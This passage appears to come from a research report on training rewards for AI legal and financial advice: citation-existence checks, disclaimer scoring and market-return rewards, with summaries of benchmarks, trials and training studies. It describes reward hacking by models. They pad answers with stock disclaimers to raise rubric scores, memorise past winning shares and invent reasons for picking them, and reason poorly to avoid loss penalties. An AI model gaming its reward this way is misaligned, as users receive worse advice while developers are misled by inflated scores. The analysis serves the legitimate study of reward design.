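1. A language model extracted more than 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court. The researchers kept 180 that took some legal reasoning to verify, and used them as examples of style.
2. The model read 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote 849 accurate parentheticals about them.
3. It altered these to produce false ones. About half of the final 3,396 claims contradict the decision, and a quarter add something that the decision does not contain.

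Seven models then received the full decision and one claim, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. The alterations differed in difficulty:

| How the claim was altered | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
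| The outcome reversed | Refuted | 96% |
| A name or statute swapped for another in the decision | Refuted | 91% |
| The majority's holding credited to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| A plausible procedural detail added | Not found | 81% |
| An argument added that the court supposedly declined to address | Not found | 80% |
| A precedent added that the decision never mentions | Not found | 72% |

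On average, the models accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the decision and 15.4% of those that went beyond it. Llama accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the figures are 4.3% and about 9.9%, so the other models were still more than twice as likely to accept a claim that went beyond the decision as one that contradicted it.

Demir and Canbaz call the hardest alteration a "phantom citation", but the added precedent can be real. A memo might state that *Ricks* distinguished a real earlier case that *Ricks* never discusses. Both cases would pass an existence check.

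The benchmark may make the reader's task look easier or harder than it is. Each model was given the right decision and only one claim to judge, whereas a reviewer of a whole memo must first find the claims that matter. Gemini 3 Flash had also extracted the parentheticals used to build the dataset, which may have helped it get the top score. But some of the errors the benchmark counts are harmless. One claim described an appeal as involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gave only the section number of that offence, so the correct label was "not found", although most lawyers would accept the description.

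PARCEL tests how models check statements about a single decision, not how they draft. It does not measure how often any model misrepresents cases in its own writing, and it does not cover missed adverse cases or misapplied rules. Its results suggest that if a reward shifted a model from inventing cases towards overstating real ones, automatic readers would catch most of the overstatements but miss a minority that sound right.

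### Quality and hallucinations in a randomised trial

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to the whole account because graders judged complete pieces of legal work. In the trial, 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer, including a client email, a legal memo and a persuasive letter. (Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 students for the published version.) Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool from the company vLex, and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model without access to a legal database. Graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used for each assignment.

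The table combines the figures given by LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*:

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality, on four of the six assignments | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Accuracy | – | Little change, lower on one assignment | Little change, higher on one assignment |
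| Hallucinations found, all assignments | 4 | 3 | 11 |

In this trial, the number of hallucinations was a poor guide to the quality of the legal reasoning. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done with Vincent, but it also showed larger gains in quality, including better legal analysis on three of the six assignments. Students using Vincent invented about as little as they did unaided, yet their work was not clearly more accurate.

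The hallucination counts are small. If every student finished, each column covers about 254 assignments, so o1-preview's 11 hallucinations are roughly one for every 23 assignments. The difference between three and four is too small to be meaningful. If each of the 14 hallucinations in AI-assisted work had been equally likely to occur with either tool, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would happen about 6% of the time. Students could also correct a tool's mistakes before submitting, so the counts do not measure the tools alone.

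Most of the gain in quality came from clarity, organisation and professionalism. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, quotes the researchers' separate, unblinded review, in which AI-assisted work read more smoothly and had fewer typing errors. If the prose improves but accuracy doesn't, errors become somewhat harder to notice, because a supervising lawyer often takes careless writing as a reason to check the law more closely.

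An earlier trial found less improvement. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4, which made them much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Models have improved a lot since both trials, so the absolute results are dated. The separation between hallucinations and quality may also have changed, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current models.

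### What court records show

If models or their users now avoid invented cases but still misuse real ones, court decisions might show this. Charlotin's database records the type of each error, and by October 2026 it listed about 2,200 matters, more than half of them from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?*.

Some judges do see a shift. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Later that year, in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, the Seventh Circuit dealt with a fake quotation attributed to a real case. UNC Law Library uses *D'Ambrosio* as an illustration.

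*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* found that fabricated citations were still the most common type of hallucination in mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Burton's student project, *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 US entries up to October 2025. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association in July, still described most of the reported incidents as involving invented cases.

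Individual entries don't show a trend either. The November 2025 entry for *Neal v. Frayer* lists one fabricated case, one false quotation and three misrepresentations. This mix seems to fit the new pattern, but *Mata* already included seven misrepresentations in 2023. A count of each type of error by year would be more useful. Charlotin offers the data for download, so somebody could produce this count, but nobody seems to have published one.

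Even a clear shift would not show that models had changed, because the database includes only errors that lawyers fail to remove and courts catch. Suppose that in each of two years, models write 100 invented cases and 100 misrepresentations into draft filings. Courts catch 80% of the invented cases that are filed, because a clerk only has to look them up, but only 10% of the misrepresentations. In the first year, nobody checks the drafts before filing, so courts record 80 invented cases and 10 misrepresentations. In the second year, lawyers look up their citations and remove 75 of the invented cases, so courts record 20 invented cases and 10 misrepresentations. The share of misrepresentations rises from 11% to 33%, although the models made the same number of each kind of error in both years.

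Lawyers have good reasons to screen for invented cases. Ontario, for example, requires parties to certify that every case they cite is "authentic", according to *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026). This requirement affects people much as an existence reward affects a model, since a party who cites a real case for the wrong legal rule can still sign the certificate honestly. Texas has proposed a broader requirement that would make whoever signs a filing vouch for its quotations and holdings as well. As such requirements spread, they will change the mix of errors again.

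The way researchers search also affects the mix of errors they find. Macintosh Zheng looked for decisions in which a Canadian court said it could not verify an authority, and found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. That search was bound to find invented cases and to miss most misrepresentations. In 54 of the decisions, the court did not name the false citations.

### Why reasoning might improve

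Fewer fabricated citations could mean better legal reasoning if a model with a search tool learns from the real cases it finds. A model drafting an answer that says only written notice starts the limitations period will search for support, find *Ricks* and *Chardon* instead, and perhaps revise the answer. That one search would then remove a fabricated authority, a missed adverse authority and perhaps a misapplied rule from the count of errors.

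A model may also invent cases because it knows little about the relevant area of law, where its reasoning is probably weakest too. If so, citation score and quality have a positive covariance, and rewarding citations should at first improve both.

Rewarding a model for citing cases that exist may only relocate its errors, because the model can still write its conclusion first and then attach any real case. LLRX reports that legal tools often respond to a user's mistaken premise by supporting it with invented or mischaracterised authorities. An existence reward penalises only the invention. Clio, which now sells Vincent, makes a similar point about retrieval, saying that the main risk moves from fabricated authorities to real ones that the tool overstates or misapplies, but it gives no figures.

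A model can also delete the citation and keep the claim, as some lawyers have done. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the court found that removing fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place was not a correction, and called it a coverup, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

The effect on reasoning therefore depends largely on whether the model consults the authority before or after it reaches a conclusion. A model without a search tool cannot look up authorities, so rewarding it for citing ones that exist can teach it only to cite what it remembers or to cite less. A model with search can reason from what it finds, but the reward does not require it to. The training results so far slightly favor the view that errors move elsewhere or reasoning stays the same. The Thai model's answers did not improve along with its citations, and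 the Chinese model mostly repeated genuine statutes. Neither team graded whether the models misrepresented authorities or misapplied rules.

### The missing experiment

Magesh and colleagues and Schwarcz and colleagues compared different tools. Two of these, Vincent and Lexis+ AI, gave the model documents it would not otherwise have had. An existence reward gives the model no new documents and changes only which of its answers training reinforces, so improvements from retrieval do not show that the reward would produce similar improvements.

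A direct test would train two versions of the same model with the same search tool, questions, number of steps and other rewards, but give only one version the existence reward. Each version would need several training runs to separate the effect of the reward from chance.

Both versions would then write memos on new questions, and lawyers would count all five types of error without knowing which version wrote each memo. Graders cannot spot a missing case from the memo alone, so experts would have to list the adverse authorities for each question beforehand. A grader who finds an invented case will also guess which version wrote the memo, so one group could check the citations while another judged the application of the rules from a copy with the case names masked.

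The comparison would take a considerable but feasible amount of lawyers' time. Suppose that memos contain about six errors other than fabrications, with a standard deviation of three, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one error at the 5% significance level. They would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1², or about 141 memos per version. If each memo takes a lawyer an hour to check, that is 282 hours. Having both versions answer the same questions would probably reduce the number of memos needed, while differences between training runs would increase it.

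The researchers should also record the number of legal statements in each memo, since a model can make fewer errors by saying less. They could also give a separate group of lawyers 20 minutes per memo and count the errors they miss. If both versions of the model made the same number of errors, but the lawyers missed more of those made by the version trained with the existence reward, that version's errors would have become harder to notice.

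## Rewarding disclosures and disclaimers

A *disclosure* is a statement that the law requires of a particular adviser in a particular situation. For example, a financial firm must tell customers whether it paid the person who recommends it in an advertisement. A general *disclaimer*, such as "this is not legal advice", fits almost any answer, and the law usually doesn't require it. A program can find either statement far more easily than it can judge the advice, so both are tempting to reward.

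A disclaimer often has no legal effect. In most US states, only a lawyer may apply the law to another person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott et al., 2026) explains that this rule usually depends on what the advice does, regardless of whether it comes from a person, a book or a chatbot. Telling the Illinois woman that her time runs from the letter is therefore legal advice, even if the answer ends by saying it isn't. Texas is an exception. In 1999 a federal court there found that the program Quicken Family Lawyer had practised law, and the state legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. The central question in a pending case, *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, is whether a chatbot can practise law at all.

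### What four rules require

The four rules below bind financial firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued two of them, a marketing rule for investment advisers (*Investment Adviser Marketing*, 2021) and Form CRS, a short summary that firms give to retail investors. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, issued *2210. Communications with the Public*, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*. All four would matter to a model that drafts messages for such a firm, but they do not automatically cover a general chatbot.

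| Rule | What triggers it | What the firm must say |
|---|---|---|
| SEC marketing rule | An adviser's advertisement contains a testimonial or endorsement | Whether the speaker is a client, whether the speaker received compensation, and any material conflicts of interest |
| Form CRS | A retail investor is about to become a client | The firm's services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, under standard headings and partly in set sentences |
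| FINRA Rule 2210 | A broker writes to retail investors | The firm's name, plus statements that depend on the content. A comparison of taxable and tax-deferred growth, for example, must say that the assumed return is not guaranteed |
| FCA COBS 4.12A | A firm promotes a high-risk investment, such as cryptoassets or peer-to-peer loans | A warning in set words, which for cryptoassets begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest" |

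A check could test whether a disclosure or disclaimer is present, whether its wording is right, whether readers will notice it, and whether it applies.

| Rule | Presence | Wording | Prominence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC marketing rule | Yes, once the program has recognised a testimonial | No set wording | Partly, from position and type size | Only with records of payments and conflicts |
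| Form CRS | Yes | Partly, since the form sets the headings, some exact sentences and questions for the client to ask, but firms write the rest | Partly, from order and page length | Only with records of the firm's fees and conflicts |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes for the firm's name | Mostly no set wording | Partly | Mostly no, since "fair and balanced" takes judgement |
| FCA COBS 4.12A | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from the web page | Only with records of the investment and its legal protection |

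Whether a disclosure is prominent usually depends on more than the model's text. Under the marketing rule, advisers must make the disclosure "clearly and prominently", according to the law firm Troutman's guide, *The SEC's New Marketing Rule*. This generally means putting it inside the advertisement, close to the testimonial and at least as prominent as the testimonial, according to The Investment Lawyer, a trade journal. The FCA requires a warning on a website to stay fixed at the top of the screen inside its own border. A chatbot's reply cannot keep a warning fixed there, so the firm has to build the warning into its app.

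Matching text is not enough to check compliance with the FCA's rule, even though the rule prescribes the whole warning word for word. A firm must leave out the words "and you are unlikely to be protected if something goes wrong" if the customer would have a protected claim. Deciding whether this applies is hard enough that the FCA suggests firms consider outside legal advice. The instruction covers three warnings, but only one contains those exact words, so a program that searched for the phrase and deleted it would leave the other two unchanged.

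The required statements also change over time, as thresholds do. Rule 2210 has long prohibited most predictions of investment performance. On 15 October 2026 the SEC approved a new exception for projected returns, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. FINRA has not yet announced when it takes effect. Firms will have to explain the assumptions and risks behind a projection. FINRA recommended no standard disclosures that would guarantee compliance, so a program will not be able to check for a fixed sentence. In its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA had already asked for comments on further changes to the rule.

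### Why a stock paragraph pays

Suppose a developer scores each answer as 0.7 × content + 0.3 × disclosures, where both parts run from 0 to 1. Raising the disclosure score from 0.3 to 1 adds 0.21 to the total, as much as raising the content score by 0.3. The content gain could require turning a mediocre answer into a good one, while the disclosure gain may require only one memorised paragraph saying that investments can lose value, tax laws can change and the reader should consult a professional.

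The paragraph can even make a worse answer win. Suppose the model writes two answers for the woman of 61 who is considering a Roth conversion:

- The first compares her tax rates now and later and asks who will inherit the account. It scores 0.8 for content and 0.3 for disclosures, a total of 0.65.
- The second gives only the 22% bracket and the $4,400 cost, followed by the stock paragraph. It scores 0.55 for content and 1 for disclosures, a total of 0.685.

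GRPO would reinforce the second answer. The model would also learn the paragraph faster than it learned to give better advice, because good advice varies from question to question and the same paragraph earns the reward on all of them.

This kind of padding has a natural limit, unlike the repeated citations in the Chinese experiment. Once every answer in a group contains the paragraph, they all get the same disclosure score, and their rewards differ only because of their content. The model still keeps the paragraph, because an answer without it would score 0.21 lower.

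### Three ways to discourage padding

A *trigger condition* makes the score depend on whether the question calls for a warning. An answer scores 1 if it gives the warning when the question calls for it or omits it when the question doesn't, and 0 otherwise. If a share *τ* of the training questions call for the warning, a model that always gives it averages *τ*, while a model that gives it only when it is called for averages 1. If this score has a weight of 0.3 in the total reward, the second model's average reward is higher by 0.3 × (1 − *τ*). The difference is 0.03 if 90% of the questions call for the warning and 0.15 if half do, so a trigger condition gives a model little incentive to tell the two kinds of question apart unless many training questions need no warning.

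*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people seeking information, gives credit for a prominent and specific disclaimer where the answer stands in for professional judgement, and for omitting a disclaimer where none is warranted. It also gives credit to answers that explain a general concept without applying it to the user. If this criterion were used as a training reward, a model could earn full marks without a warning by explaining what a Roth conversion is and saying nothing about the user's own. A developer can prevent this by deciding whether a warning is due from the question, not the answer.

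A penalty for irrelevant warnings discourages the stock paragraph more directly. For a woman of 61, the 10% tax on retirement withdrawals before age 59½ is irrelevant, but the rule that earnings in a first Roth account become tax-free only after five years might matter. If each irrelevant warning lowers the disclosure score by 0.2, a paragraph with four of them reduces the score from 1 to 0.2, below the 0.3 it started from. But the model can respond with vaguer warnings, such as "Tax consequences depend on your circumstances," which is relevant to every tax question but doesn't help answer any. A heavy penalty may also lead the model to drop any warning it is unsure about, including the one about the five-year rule.

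Under a length limit, a warning paragraph leaves less room for advice. Suppose an answer may have 400 words, and its content score is 0.8 if all of them go on advice and falls in proportion as warnings take up space. A warning paragraph of *w* words then lowers the reward by 0.7 × 0.8 × *w*/400 and adds 0.21, so it raises the total reward only if it is shorter than 150 words. If the limit were 200 words and a full-length answer of advice alone still scored 0.8, the paragraph would have to be shorter than 75 words.

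The easiest way to meet a length limit is to use a very short warning, such as "capital at risk". The FCA reports in *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* that consumers often do not read this phrase and that it is often ineffective. The FCA prescribes no wording for mainstream investments, such as ordinary funds, and says generic warnings can distract people from the risks that matter. It supports statements that explain risks and benefits together. Wisdom Council (2026) tested statements of this kind on consumers, including "Investments can also fall, so you could get back less than you put in". A program that searched for "capital at risk" would give no reward for that sentence, even though it would reward the often ineffective phrase.

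### A training run that rewarded disclaimers

No published experiment appears to have rewarded disclaimers in legal or financial advice, but one in medicine comes close. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts. Each prompt came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and another language model judged which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

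In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, received 8.4%. Three leading models also rated the answers after training, on a scale from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubrics.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer criteria met | 25.6% | 60.4% |
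| All criteria met | 29.2% | 42.7% |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Safety rating | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness rating | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Overall rating | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Scores improved most on disclaimer criteria, by 34.9 points. These criteria carried 8.4% of the weight but produced about 22% of the total gain (0.084 × 34.9 is roughly 2.9 of the 13.5 points). The padding example predicts this, since a disclaimer is easier to learn than a specific medical fact. The judges did not rate the answers as safer with the additional disclaimers. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, the model also met more disclaimer criteria, but its safety rating hardly moved, from 5.11 to 5.14.

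The experiment does not show that disclaimers caused the fall in overall quality. The rubrics rewarded many other additions, and the longer answers contained more false claims as well as more caveats. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that boilerplate can satisfy disclaimer criteria, but they did not measure how much of the new text was boilerplate. They also trained each version only once and used ratings from models instead of doctors.

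### How often models add disclaimers

Disclaimers have become rarer in at least some medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images. They did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer.

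Models refer people to professionals much more often than they disclaim expertise. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 41 models and 35,055 answers about mental health. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended a professional, but only 14% said that the model was an AI, not a doctor, or not qualified. Twenty-one models included such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers. The study found no clear pattern across generations of models, so the steep decline that Sharma and colleagues measured may not extend to every kind of medical question.

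The best recent figures in law also concern referrals. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into conversations and tried them on 23 chatbots from 2023 to 2026. Of the answers, 81.0% referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid organisation, and 61.5% did so in strong terms. The rate ranged from 96.0% for Google's Gemma 2-2B to 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest. Newer models made fewer referrals, but this trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The evidence that newer models give more legal advice is much stronger (p = 0.0038).

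The referral rate also fell between the first and second answers in a conversation for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. A reward based only on the first answer would not reflect this drop.

Company policy may explain part of the change in legal answers. In its published 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares the model to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, which came after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which came before it, but the two models also differ in other ways.

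Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for financial answers.

### How people respond to disclosures

The best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), found that disclosure can make advice worse. People guessed the value of coins in a jar after an adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. For some of the advisers who earned more from high guesses, the experimenters told the guessers about this incentive.

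| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure led guessers to discount the advice by about $6 instead of about $3. But advisers raised their figures by about $4, so the guesses ended up higher. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that disclosure could backfire.

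Other experiments limit the finding. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing the adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers refuse a conflict of interest, and more refused when they would have had to disclose it. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on what else the adviser and the client can do.

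A language model earns no commission, and a disclaimer doesn't make it feel permitted to mislead. The finding about guessers is more likely to apply, because a person who reads a general warning must still decide how much to discount the advice. The reward can also produce behaviour somewhat like the advisers', though for a different reason. In the Roth example, the reward for the stock paragraph was enough to make up for weaker advice.

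### When a disclaimer helps

The simplest argument for rewarding disclosures is that firms have to make them. A UK firm that promotes a cryptoasset without the prescribed warning breaks the FCA's rules, however good the rest of the promotion is. The model may need training to recognise when a disclosure is due, but the developer does not need to reward it for reciting fixed wording, because software can insert that after the model has written its answer.

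Disclaimers can also help readers judge how much to trust an answer. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, readers can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. If the model instead puts a warning on only 30 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones, then 53% of those 30 are wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. Readers then know which answers are more worth paying a professional to check. Rewarding the model for having a disclaimer on every answer trains it to put the same disclaimer on all of them.

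Referrals matter most when the model lacks facts. Lawyers who reviewed some of the conversations for Escher and colleagues criticised the chatbots for not asking about essential facts, but approved when the chatbots encouraged people to seek help and listed resources. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, so a referral to free legal aid may be more useful than a general one.

A useful referral for the Illinois woman would explain that her deadline depends on what her manager said at the meeting, and advise her to take any notes or emails about it to an employment lawyer or legal aid office this week. A check for the word "lawyer" would score "Consult a lawyer" just as highly.

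## Rewarding advice by market returns

An *outcome reward* is based on what happens after the model gives its advice, such as a market return or a court's decision. Suppose a model recommends a share at $50, and ten trading days later the price is $52. The return is 4%, which a program can calculate without a judge or an answer key. If the market index rose 1% over the same ten days, the *excess return* is 3%. Both figures are exact, but they mostly reflect events the model could not have foreseen, so they are weak evidence of whether the recommendation was good.

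### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a model's recommendations earn an average excess return of *m* a year, with a volatility (standard deviation) of *v*, and let *S* = *m* / *v*. After *T* years the average has a standard error of *v* / √*T*. The *t-statistic*, which counts how many standard errors the average lies above zero, is therefore

*t* = *m* / (*v* / √*T*) = *S* × √*T*.

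Researchers usually want *t* to reach about 2 before they rule out luck. If the recommendations beat the index by 5 percentage points a year with a volatility of 10 points, *S* is 0.5, which is a good record for a professional investor. Reaching *t* = 2 then takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years.

The last column assumes that returns follow a normal distribution.

| *S* | Years to reach *t* = 2 | Chance of beating the index over ten trading days |
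|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | – | 50% |
| 0.25 | 64 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 54% |
| 1 | 4 | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 65% |

A reward based on ten-day returns would penalise a model with an *S* of 0.5 for 46% of its recommendations.

*FinSMART* (2026) argues that GRPO suits noisy markets because it compares answers only within a group. This comparison removes any movement that affects all the answers equally, such as a fall in the whole market, but not chance movements in individual shares. Suppose four answers recommend different shares, whose excess returns are, by chance, +3%, +1%, −1% and −3%. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training reinforces the luckiest choice most strongly. Two answers that recommend the same share also get the same reward, even if one gives sound reasons and the other invents them.

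### Why a year of returns contains few separate results

Training averages over many rewards, so noise in market returns would matter less if a developer had enough independent outcomes. But it may take 20 years to find out whether advice about retirement savings was right, so developers measure returns over much shorter periods.

If a model makes a recommendation every trading day and the developer measures each one's return over a short period, such as ten trading days, the periods overlap. Monday's period and Tuesday's have nine days in common. A year then gives about 250 returns but only 25 separate ten-day periods.

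Share prices also move together. If *n* returns each have a correlation of *ρ* with the others, their average is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent returns. If the correlation is 0.5, the average return on 15 recommendations made on the same day is less reliable than the average of two independent returns. Subtracting the index return lowers the correlation, but returns on recommendations concentrated in one industry still rise and fall together.

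*AlphaPilot* (2026) scores a set of trading signals on how well its ranking of many shares matches their later returns, which gives more information from each period. This suits a fund that holds many shares, but it does not grade a single recommendation to a client.

### When the model already knows what happened

Developers can avoid the wait by training on past markets, but the model's earlier training data may already include what happened in them. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, the main US share index, to within 1% for dates covered by its training. Its errors were much larger for later dates. If developers reward such a model for picking shares in 2020, the model can earn the reward by recalling which companies did well.

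Future information can also enter through the data. *Agentic Trading* (2026) lists shuffled dates, price averages that include later days, and articles written with hindsight as examples. A developer can remove these from the prompt, but *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that input controls do not address what the model has memorised. Some researchers hide company names and dates, which makes it harder for the model to recall memorised information.

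The effect on published results seems to be large. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), tests with the FINSABER evaluation framework showed that much of the excess return reported for language models vanishes after controlling for this leakage and for the omission of failed companies. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) more cautiously attributes a "non-trivial share" of the models' apparent skill to memorisation.

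Recent models show a similar pattern. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models on US shares in three successive periods from May 2025 to June 2026. The models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points out of 100 between the first period and the last. A *momentum* rule, which predicts that recent price movements will continue, stayed near 42. In the last period it scored 42.48, ahead of GPT-5.6 at 38.61 and Claude Fable 5 at 36.17. The models may have memorized data from some of the earlier months. A harder market could also explain the decline, but the momentum rule's steady score makes that less likely.

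### One return, three clients

Even a perfectly reliable return would leave out the client. Suppose a model tells three people to put $20,000 into a share fund, which rises 12% in a year:

| Client | What the recommendation meant for the client |
|---|---|
| A woman of 30 saving for retirement, with no debts | Probably suitable, since she can wait out a fall |
| The woman of 61, if she needs the money for a new roof within a year | Unsuitable, since a fall could have left her unable to pay for it |
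| A man who owes $20,000 on a credit card at 22% interest | Unsuitable, since repaying the debt would have left him about $2,000 better off |

A reward based on the return gives all three recommendations the same score. In a rising market it also favours riskier funds for everyone, including people who cannot afford a loss.

US suitability standards require an adviser to consider the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether four OpenAI models do this. They wrote 1,000 client profiles in which these facts varied almost independently, and asked each model to build portfolios from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to see which facts predicted the portfolios. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight,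 and income had little influence. GPT-5.4, the largest model of the newer family, used the facts more evenly.

Ross and Lo argue only that no suitable method of advising could depend almost entirely on one fact, not that each client has one correct portfolio. Training on returns would not correct such dependence, because a portfolio's return is the same whoever holds it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) uses a standard closer to the client's needs. It compares a model's advice with the saving and investment choices that are optimal in an economic model of a person's whole life. That standard takes account of the client's situation, but it depends on the economic model's assumptions.

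### Trade-R1: a model trained on Chinese share returns

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how a reward based on returns affects a model's reasoning in *Trade-R1*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on daily Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. Each prompt also described one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends, and the model chose shares and explained its choices. The reward was the portfolio's excess return over ten days, minus trading costs.

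The researchers also measured how well each answer fitted the news. A program collected the passages about the chosen shares, and another language model scored three things from 0 to 1: whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning supported the choice, and whether the passages supported the choice. The *consistency score* is the average of the three.

The models were tested on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. "Returns only" means training without the consistency score. The last two versions add that score to the reward in different ways.

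| | Chinese return | Consistency | Hallucination rate | US return | Consistency | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Consistency added | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Return scaled by consistency | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.777 | 0.080 |

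Training on returns alone raised the Chinese return by five points, but it also halved the consistency score and increased the hallucination rate about twelvefold. A developer who tracked only the Chinese return would have counted this as an improvement. The US return fell by more than four points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model memorised shares that had done well during training and made up reasons for choosing them. The US result fits that explanation, because remembering successful Chinese shares would not help the model choose US ones. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so the model may also have known some of the training period's returns before this training began.

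The loss of consistency is better established than the changes in return. Each trained version's figures average five runs, but all the runs used the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. Both markets also rose strongly during those months, and the extra return came with extra risk. On Chinese shares, the returns-only model's largest fall from a peak was 10.9%, compared with 4.2% for the index. In both countries, the index had a better ratio of return to volatility than any trained model.

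### Scaling the return by consistency

The repaired reward depends on the excess return *r* and the consistency score *s*:

- *r* × (0.5 + *s*), if *r* is positive;
- *r* × (2 − *s*), if *r* is zero or negative.

| | Unsupported (*s* = 0) | Fully supported (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4% | +2% | +6% |
| Loss of 4% | −8% | −4% |

Losses need their own formula because multiplying every return by *s* would reduce the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was bad. Sun and colleagues trained a model with this multiplication, and its consistency score averaged 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones. They conclude that the model learned to avoid penalties by reasoning badly. But it did not know which shares would fall when it wrote its answers, so badly supported choices may have lost money more often. With a separate formula for losses, consistency on losing choices was 0.966.

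The researchers argue that the repair also makes the reward less noisy, because halving an unsupported gain cuts its variance to a quarter. This argument doesn't apply to unsupported losses, which count double and so have four times the variance. If returns are pure luck and follow a normal distribution around zero, the reward for an unsupported choice has about 1.8 times the variance of the plain return.

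A simpler explanation is that the formula rewards consistency directly. In the table, full support adds four points to the reward whether the share gains or loses 4%. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 always adds the absolute value of the return. The other version, *r* + 2*s*, also rewards consistency and raised the Chinese score almost as much.

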